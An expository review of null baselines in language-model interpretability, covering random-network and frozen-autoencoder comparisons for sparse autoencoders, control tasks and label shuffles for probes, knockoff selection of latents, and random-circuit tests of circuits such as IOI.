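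On these two tests, the random network's SAEs did about as well as or worse than its raw activations. But in a related test of whether switching off a concept's latents affects only that concept, the random network scored higher than the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between models, because the classifiers start from different accuracies. Their random network had only its initial weights, so a re-randomised network with weights as large as the trained network's would be a stricter comparison.

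The forum commenter who attributed the similar scores to single-token latents also said that an SAE trained on a random transformer would never find a latent that tracks position in the text. That seems doubtful, since even an untrained transformer processes tokens in order and receives information about their positions.

### A reference for what training adds

A random network has enough structure that probes trained on its activations can be quite accurate. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, probes on the raw activations reached 84% accuracy with the random network and 94% with the trained one. This doesn't require the random network to understand the text. If every token has its own fixed random vector, the average of the vectors in a passage is a compressed record of how often each token occurs, and those counts are enough to tell French from German.

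In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of transformers and left the other weights random. The networks still learned to carry out several algorithms. The paper also describes earlier work in which the outputs of random image networks supported nearly the same accuracy on some visual tasks as the outputs of trained networks.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, applies this point to a comparison between language models and brains. Parra trained 25 small models on either simple English stories or computer code, and measured how well their activations predicted people's brain responses to English sentences. On one set of brain scans, the correlation was 0.122 for the English models, 0.069 for the code models, and 0.064 for untrained networks, so code training added almost nothing. Without the untrained networks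 as a reference, 0.069 would look like evidence that learning to program makes a network slightly more like a brain.

Parra calls the untrained networks a matched reference rather than a chance level. These networks already split text into tokens, process them in a set order and compute many random nonlinear functions of the input. The analysis then fits a separate predictor to the brain data, and that predictor can use all of this.

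The distinction affects how to read a p-value. When a researcher shuffles labels between exchangeable documents, the real arrangement is one more draw from the null model if the null hypothesis is true. Nobody thinks a trained network's weights are a draw from a normal distribution, so rejecting that hypothesis is of little interest. The size of the difference, 0.122 against 0.064, is more informative because it shows how much of the score comes from training on English.

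Researchers still need several random networks, and preferably several trained ones, because the exchangeable unit is a whole training run. In Parra's comparison, all five English models beat all three untrained networks. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight networks are untrained, so even this perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/56, or about 0.036. A second test, which used the sizes of the scores and corrected for several comparisons, gave 0.145. Scoring thousands of latents from one random network would not improve these p-values.

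### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

A random network may score well because the SAE and its labeller can find patterns in almost anything. Researchers can test the SAE more directly by leaving the language model unchanged and preventing parts of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a simpler experiment in which they knew the right answer.

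Four types of SAE were trained on artificial activations built from known features that switched on independently. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered more. Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE's dictionary contains the true features, since many dictionaries can describe the same data well.

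TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. With about 100 active latents, the cosine between a true feature and its closest latent averaged 0.825 for TopK and between 0.375 and 0.499 for the other types. Korznikov and colleagues nonetheless call TopK's advantage an artefact of their artificial set-up, because partly frozen TopK SAEs remained competitive with a fully trained one on a real language model. That doesn't follow, because their main argument is that scores on real models can't be used to distinguish learned features from random parts. The same scores therefore can't show that TopK failed to learn features.

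For the real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they tried three restrictions:

- A frozen decoder keeps the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. The SAE can learn only when each latent should be active and how strongly.
- A frozen encoder uses random projections to determine when latents are active. The SAE can learn only their directions.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

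They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces. Labelling accuracy is how often a language model can tell from a latent's label whether the latent is active on a passage. Probing accuracy is how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession. The editing score is based on replacing some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still associate the city with French.

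The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on labelling (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the 0.69 for probing came from a frozen decoder that scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing.

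The soft-frozen decoder also came closest on reconstruction. One soft-frozen SAE had an average labelling accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the SAE can choose

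w = 0.8r + 0.6u,

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Almost any feature in a large space is nearly at right angles to r, so the latent can have a cosine of about 0.6 with it. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a feature and a random direction is typically 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. The soft-frozen latent can point towards the feature nearly 30 times as strongly. Even the best of 73,728 random directions, the number in this SAE, would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

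Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent aligning with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, where aligning means that the feature has a cosine of at least 0.8 with some starting direction. The calculation does not rule out a latent that represents the feature with a cosine of 0.6. Soft-freezing also leaves the encoder unrestricted, so the latent can learn to be active exactly when the feature is present, which is what labelling and probing test.

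A mixed direction should also work for editing. A push along w moves the activation 0.6 units towards the feature for every 0.8 units in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim found that GPT-2 small responds less to isotropic random directions than to directions in which its activations usually vary. If the same holds for Gemma, a somewhat stronger push would produce the desired edit, and the random part would do little harm.

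Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. These are their results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, together with the largest learned component that each limit allows:

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
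| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They stress that probing and editing results change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. But even at 0.95, the learned component can be 15 times the typical chance value. Only the fully frozen SAE in the last row removes it, and its explained variance and editing performance are much lower. On probing, however, the fully frozen SAE does slightly better than the soft-frozen ones. The criticism is therefore convincing for probing, but the editing results suggest that learned directions matter.

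Random starting directions can also carry information from the language model. Korznikov and colleagues drew some frozen directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, which depends on what Gemma learned. This raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 and the probing score from 0.669 to 0.692. The 0.69 in their abstract comes from this frozen decoder.

### What the scores mean without a good SAE

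The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. At layer 12, the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above this level, the frozen encoder 0.14 above it (at 0.641), and the two fully frozen decoders only 0.05 to 0.06 above it.

At the other two places they tested, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. Hardly any editing took place with either, so these scores can't show whether trained SAEs edit better than the baselines.

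The baseline for probing is higher than 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues reported 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B when they probed coordinates of the residual stream directly, without an SAE. The fully trained SAE scored 0.721, a modest gain of about 0.07, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.659, a gain of about 0.01. The difference of 0.06 between the two SAEs, though small on a scale from 0 to 1, is most of the fully trained SAE's gain.

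Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times and tested whether the full SAE did better than the baselines. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the 19 probing and editing comparisons without a significant advantage are weak evidence that the full SAE and the baselines perform equally well. One of the 30 baselines also appears to have failed completely, with zero explained variance and a probing score of exactly 0.5, so beating it meant little.

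By early December 2026 there was no well-known replication of these frozen-SAE experiments and no detailed published reply. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusions vary in strength. In the abstract of their November 2026 version, they suggest that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract on the conference page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they conclude only that current scores are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this second conclusion much better.

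### Randomising the model or the tool

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, so a high score in their test means that the score doesn't require anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised and froze parts of the SAE. A high score in that case means that the SAE doesn't need to learn everything it normally learns to reach it, but the language model may still have learned a great deal.

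For example, a trained model may give similar activations to words with similar meanings. A random projection will then sometimes be high for a whole group of related words, and a labeller will describe the latent as a concept. Korznikov and colleagues found frozen-encoder latents with plausible labels like this. The SAE did not learn when to activate these latents, so the grouping comes from the language model. On a random network, the same projection would be more likely to select unrelated words.

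Researchers can test some claims against only one of these nulls. A random language model has not learned which country Paris is in, so there is no fact to edit, but researchers can still compare a trained SAE with a frozen one. They need a random network to test whether training gives a model's later layers more abstract concepts than its early ones, because a frozen SAE would still be applied to activations that training had organised.

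Labelling scores seem insensitive to how many latents an SAE has and how many are active per token. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only two latents for each residual-stream coordinate and four active latents per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their usual SAE, yet its labelling scores were similar. These scores help check whether a label describes when a latent is active, but they are weak evidence that the latent is part of the model's computation.

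Neither team reports the remaining combination, a frozen SAE on a random network. It would show what score the text, the labeller and a search through thousands of latents can produce when neither the model nor the SAE has learned its usual structure. Researchers could then see whether a good score needs a trained model, a trained SAE or both. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one processor, so the extra comparison is practical for models of that size. It would be better to repeat it with several random starts, since even fully trained SAEs learn partly different latents from different starts.

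## Probes: shuffled labels, control tasks and random networks

A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what a model has learned. For example, a flexible probe trained to read parts of speech from a model's activations may memorise that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Memorising also works on held-out text, because most of its words occur in the training text, and giving every English word its most common part of speech is right about nine times in ten. The activations then only need to identify the word the model has just read, and layers with random weights preserve that information too.

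### A random part of speech for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn in proportion to how common each part of speech is. A word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

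Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

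The large hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes are usually much larger than necessary. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize them, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity can be negative. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word was randomly assigned a fixed rule, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control. The control can be easier because its answer depends only on the word and its position in the sentence, while the real answer depends on the rest of the sentence.

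Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare layers. Linear probes for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was barely more accurate than the untrained network, but it had the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on information derived from context.

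That is plausible but indirect. The three accuracies differ by less than a point, so nearly all of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, where the scores were 65.2 for the second layer, 71.2 for the first and 75.7 for the untrained network. A layer can become more selective just by retaining less information about which word it is processing.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection after testing a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper faults the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. If the activations identify the word, they also determine its random label, so a probe that reads them well will also do well on the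 control task.

Selectivity is therefore better read as a rough measure of a probe's capacity to memorise than as a test of what the model represents. It also does not give a p-value, because real parts of speech depend on context ("run" can be a noun or a verb) and so the real labels do not come from the same distribution as the random ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to calculate this is to train the probe on growing portions of the data and add up its losses on each new portion. Memorised labels take more bits because the probe can't predict a word's label until it has trained on that word, whereas it can learn a general rule from only a few examples. The paper reports that this measure doesn't need the careful tuning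 of probe size that selectivity does.

### Choosing which labels to shuffle

Many researchers shuffle the labels across all examples, without regard to words. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a probe that sorts the evidence given to a model into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. A score near one third was the only likely outcome with shuffled labels, because no probe can predict random labels on new examples better than chance, however much it memorises. The paper takes the drop as a sign that the probe depends on meaningful labels. The drop does establish that the labels are related to the activations, but a difference in wording between the classes would be enough to produce that relationship.

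In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a case where such a shuffle does not reveal that probes also score highly on an untrained model. They gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and trained probes on its last activations to predict which number was the right answer. On three such tasks, the probes scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the fully trained model, and below 0.56 when the labels were shuffled. But with the real labels, they already scored 0.86 to 0.89 on the same model before any training.

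An untrained network can't compare numbers, but its activations preserve information about which two numbers it received. A linear probe can then learn a value for each number and subtract the second number's value from the first's. He and colleagues put each pair of numbers in either the training data or the test data, but the individual numbers appeared in both. They conclude that these probes do not show that the model encodes the comparison.

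A better shuffle preserves anything other than the property that the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when the researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives every position a single random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. This second control is the matched null for the claim that something other than position matters. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another,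 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The unit of shuffling also matters. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies tasks such as parity, in which the correct label changes from one position in a sequence to the next. The control shuffles whole label sequences between inputs, so each label sequence keeps its pattern over time. Control probes for parity stayed within 0.002 of 0.5, while real probes reached at least 0.9997.

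None of these shuffles can show whether the model was needed, because a classifier might detect the property from the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore also trains a classifier on short strings of characters from the text, without any activations. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has already seen a test's questions, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. If a text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model computed the property.

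### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a demonstration modelled on the dead salmon study. The researchers took BERT, an early Google language model, gave it random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment. Several did, at p < 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

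The correlations are the same kind of error as the salmon result. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect the correlations to survive a correction. The probe probably also succeeds because a random network's averaged activations retain information about which words were in the text. That information is enough to predict sentiment to some extent, just as it is enough to tell French from German. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

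The proposed remedy is a formal test. The researchers train the same probe on 100 randomised copies of the network and rank the trained network's score among them. They tried it on three properties:

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Every layer better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
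| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | z of about 100 | z of about 25 in the last layers |

BERT may encode sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, although it never became significant, and counting words is already a good way to judge a review. The paper gives a similar warning about parts of speech, since much of that information is in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A task that can't be solved from the words alone would be a fairer test of what the layers contribute.

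The third row repeats an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which found that probes could read the locations of places from language models' activations. The random networks in this test kept their trained embeddings, and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. Because z also depends on how much the random networks differ from one another, its fall from 100 to 25 does not mean that three quarters of the effect disappeared. Training produced the embeddings too, so the test shows where the model stores its rough map of the world and does not show that the model lacks one.

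A test that randomises all the weights can still produce dead-salmon results, although the paper says it cannot. A new random network would pass at the 5% level about one time in 20, and more often if the researcher tests every layer without correcting for multiple tests.

The paper also lists other nulls and points out that they answer different questions. For a probe, and with Hewitt and Liang's control added, the questions are roughly these:

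| Null | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Are the activations related to the property at all? |
| A random label for each word | How much could this probe memorise? |
| All weights random | Does the probe need anything the model learned? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers re-randomised | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
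| A partly trained model | Had the model learned this by an earlier point? |
| A random rotation of the activations | Does the result depend on individual coordinates? |

A rotation is useless as a null for a linear probe. If Q rotates every activation h, the probe's direction w can rotate with it, and

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h.

A probe trained on the rotated activations will reach the same accuracy as one trained on the original activations, unless its training favours particular coordinates. Rotation mixes all the neurons, so it is a sensible null for the claim that a single neuron represents something.

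### Words matched for frequency and length

He and colleagues' main use of probes is a good example of how to match a null. They wanted to know when a language model's unembeddings, the vectors it uses to score candidate next tokens, start to reflect meaning. They trained probes on 32 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Pythia-160M. Each probe had to separate the tokens in one of 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rest of the vocabulary. They averaged each probe's accuracy on members and on non-members, so that guessing would score 0.5. The median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

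A probe might manage this without any information about meaning. Animal words could be rarer or shorter than average, and rare tokens may have unembeddings of a different length from common ones. He and colleagues used three controls:

- A probe that sees only such surface properties of each token, including its frequency, its number of characters and the length of its vector.
- Random categories, in which a token from the same bin replaces each real member. The bins combine frequency, number of characters, vector length, whether the token begins with a space, and its broad type, such as lowercase word or punctuation.
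- The real tokens with their category labels shuffled within the same bins.

The surface properties predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 of 143,000 onward, the real probes had higher median accuracy. By then, the probes for 33 of the 35 categories also beat the 95th percentile of both random controls, and by step 1,000 all of them did. With only 20 surrogates of each kind, no single category can be significant after correction for 35 tests. The count is still convincing, because only about two categories should beat a given threshold by chance.

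One category beat both random controls only because its probe recognised variants of words in its training data. Pythia has separate tokens for "dog" and "Dog", and 37% of category members in the test data had a variant of the same word in the training data. When He and colleagues put all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell only to 0.841, but accuracy for nouns describing relations dropped to 0.500 at every checkpoint. That category has 24 tokens from just 14 words, while the randomly chosen members of the controls seldom include several variants of one word. Drawing whole groups of variants from each bin would have corrected for this. He and colleagues did not rerun the random controls on the new split, though 34 of the 35 categories still beat the old thresholds from step 1,000 onwards.

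### A decoy for every latent

A researcher may also want to know which of many SAE latents carry information about a label. Testing each one separately is a poor way to find out, because a latent may predict the label only through its correlation with another. Statisticians have a method for this, introduced in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) and extended in *Panning for Gold* (2016). It adds a synthetic copy of every variable, called a knockoff, that must satisfy two conditions:

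- Swapping any of the variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged. In particular, each knockoff has the same correlations with the other variables as its original does.
- Once the real variables are known, the knockoffs carry no further information about the label.

The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit one classifier to the real latents and the knockoffs together.
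2. Give each latent a score W, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.
3. Choose a target q for the false discovery rate, and find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) is no more than q.
4. Select the latents that score at least t.

If a latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, the classifier can't distinguish it from its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method needs no p-values, so it avoids the half-million surrogates that a Bonferroni correction would require for a large dictionary.

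*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in the SAE, and set q to 0.1. The procedure selected 129 latents, with a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 latents can therefore have scored −0.158 or below, because 12/129 is under 0.1 and 13/129 is over it.

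Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false positives but not misses. Two latents that respond to the same words may both be rejected because neither adds much information beyond the other. The construction may also miss many informative latents, because it sets the distance between latents and knockoffs by the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If some latents are nearly redundant, that eigenvalue is small and every knockoff nearly duplicates its original.

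The selected latents' scores average 5.4 times the size of the others', which Enkhbayar cites as evidence of a real separation. Some of that gap comes from the selection, since choosing the top quarter of scores from normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

### Normal knockoffs for sparse activations

The limit on false positives depends on the first condition, that latents and knockoffs are interchangeable. Enkhbayar writes in the list of contributions that the method does not assume normality, but acknowledges a "Gaussian surrogate" in the abstract. The formula for the knockoffs multiplies the real activations by a matrix and adds normal noise, which is exact only for normally distributed variables.

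SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked latent in the study is active on 5.2% of sentences and exactly zero on the rest. Its knockoff is almost never exactly zero because of the added noise, so the two are easy to tell apart. A normal variable with the same mean and standard deviation as this latent would also be negative at least 41% of the time.

It is less clear how much harm this does. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proved that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in modelling each variable's distribution given the others, so a small error is tolerable. Some large errors have also proved harmless. *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019) used normal knockoffs on variables that were nearly always −2, 0 or 2, and the false discovery rate stayed under control. *Asymptotic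 FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found the same in almost all its tests on HIV mutations, which are either present or absent.

Fan and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, normal knockoffs are good enough if the scores depend only on the variables' means and covariances. Enkhbayar's scores come from a logistic regression, which depends on more than means and covariances, so the proof doesn't cover those scores.

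Other results show knockoffs doing worse when they are based on the wrong distribution. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) generated data from a mixture of three normal distributions. With knockoffs based on a single normal distribution, 56% of the selected variables were false, compared with 18% for knockoffs based on a mixture. The case closest to an SAE is in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), where knockoffs based on a normal distribution failed to control the false discovery rate for variables that were mostly zero and otherwise normally distributed.

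The 129 latents have therefore not been shown to meet the target of 10% false positives, though the true figure could be close to it. Data on gut bacteria have a similar excess of zeros. *BRIDGE-KO*, a method for predicting how patients respond to immunotherapy, builds knockoffs from a normal distribution but describes the bacteria it selects as candidates, without claiming a formal false discovery rate. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) instead uses a distribution that allows for extra zeros. SAE activations are not counts, but a similar model could combine a probability of zero with a separate distribution for the positive values.

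*Deep Knockoffs* describes a check that would settle most of the question. A researcher keeps the real activations of the 512 latents, picks 50 of the latents, and generates artificial labels that depend only on those 50. The researcher then runs the whole selection on these labels. The proportion of false discoveries is the fraction of selected latents that are not among the 50, and repeating this with many sets of labels would show whether the average stays below 10%. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, so it would also help to draw new knockoffs for the real labels and see how many of the 129 latents are selected again.

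## Circuits: random circuits and circuits from other tasks

A probe can read information that the model never uses. A claim that a circuit carries out a task is easier to test, because researchers can disable (ablate) parts of the model and check whether it still does the task.

The standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model is given a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". The usual measure is the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom". The parts of the circuit are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. All read from the residual stream and add to it, so an edge can run from any part to any later one.

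Researchers test a circuit either by disabling the rest of the model, to see whether the circuit is enough to perform the task, or by disabling the circuit, to see whether the model needs it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes the first test. The model runs on a normal prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names. Circuits often contain less than 5% of the edges, so most edges carry activations from the corrupted prompt.

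Other researchers set the disabled activations to zero or to their average. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A neuron's activation may never be zero in normal use, so the model may fail because the value is unusual rather than because it lost information. Ablation can also understate a part's importance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT-2 has backup heads that compensate for disabled ones on the IOI task.

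A raw score from any method means little without a reference distribution, because disabling a tenth of a network may harm it whichever tenth is chosen. When the IOI circuit was first described, its faithfulness score was 0.2, where 0 is a perfect match with the full model. Nobody can say whether 0.2 is good without knowing what other circuits of that size would score.

### Random paths through the network

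Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built the first full set of statistical tests for circuits. They started from three criteria: the circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should be unable to do it, and the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. Each criterion has a strict test:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
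- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's scores. The test shuffles the full model's scores among the prompts and checks whether the real relationship is stronger than the shuffled ones.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. An edge of the circuit is unnecessary if its removal has a larger effect than these removals in significantly fewer than 90% of comparisons.

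In all three tests, the null hypothesis is what the researcher hopes is true, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject it. A circuit is therefore more likely to pass when there is less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

They tested six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the true circuits are known for those two.

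| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr-P | Compute the proportion of x's in a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a Python function's description | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
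| IOI | Give the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete the end year of an event so that it follows the start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The main text lists the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing the minimality test. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

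The equivalence test is strict, because a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails as badly as a useless one. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three natural circuits beat it on 3% to 10%. A good circuit can also fail the independence test. If some names are easier than others for any network, the scores of the full model and the remainder will be related even if the remainder can't do the task.

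Shi and colleagues therefore added looser tests that compare the circuit with random ones. They draw a random circuit by taking random walks through the network from input to output, keeping the edges along the way, until the circuit has the required number of edges. Unlike rewiring, this leaves every connection in place and changes only which ones stay on. Walks are better than picking edges separately because a small set of separately picked edges would be mostly dead ends and fail for that reason alone.

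They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. The published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to establish this at the 5% level. The ordinary rank formula gives nearly the same cut-off, since (1 + 4)/(1 + 100) is just under 0.05.

The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the whole model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30%. These results are less impressive than they sound, because nearly every large random circuit is missing something important. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, the chance that it keeps all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A published circuit can therefore beat large random circuits even if many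 of its own edges do nothing. That seems to have happened here, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

The reverse test disabled each circuit and compared the damage with the effect of disabling random circuits of the same size. Disabling any of the four natural circuits did more damage than disabling random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, disabling the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than disabling random ones.

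The damage can be misleading. In the IOI and greater-than tasks, replacing all of the model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, possibly because a partial replacement mixes activations from two prompts. This mixture can push the score further from its original value than the corrupted prompt alone would. Replacing the activations with zeros instead did not produce this pattern.

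### Removing another task's circuit

The random circuits match the published ones in size and connectedness, but not in how much the model depends on their parts for other tasks. Some parts may be necessary for processing any text. A circuit that contains them will beat most random circuits on any task, even if nothing in the circuit is specific to that task.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this by disabling the circuits of other tasks. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science questions.

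For each prompt, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of 1,000 prompts. They did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, which they call components, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They ran both versions with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of replacing each part's activation without running the model separately for every part.

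They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed the task's own circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new prompts. They then subtracted the average drop caused by zeroing the other five tasks' circuits.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
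| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

At the component level, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, except for IOI, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. But few neurons recurred across prompts. The model with the fewest neurons has 229,376, so a single prompt's circuit there has about 22,900. A reuse of 3.9% means about 900 of them belong to the task's circuit, which can therefore have at most about 1,800 neurons, under 1% of the total. In one model, results for SAE latents were similar to those for neurons.

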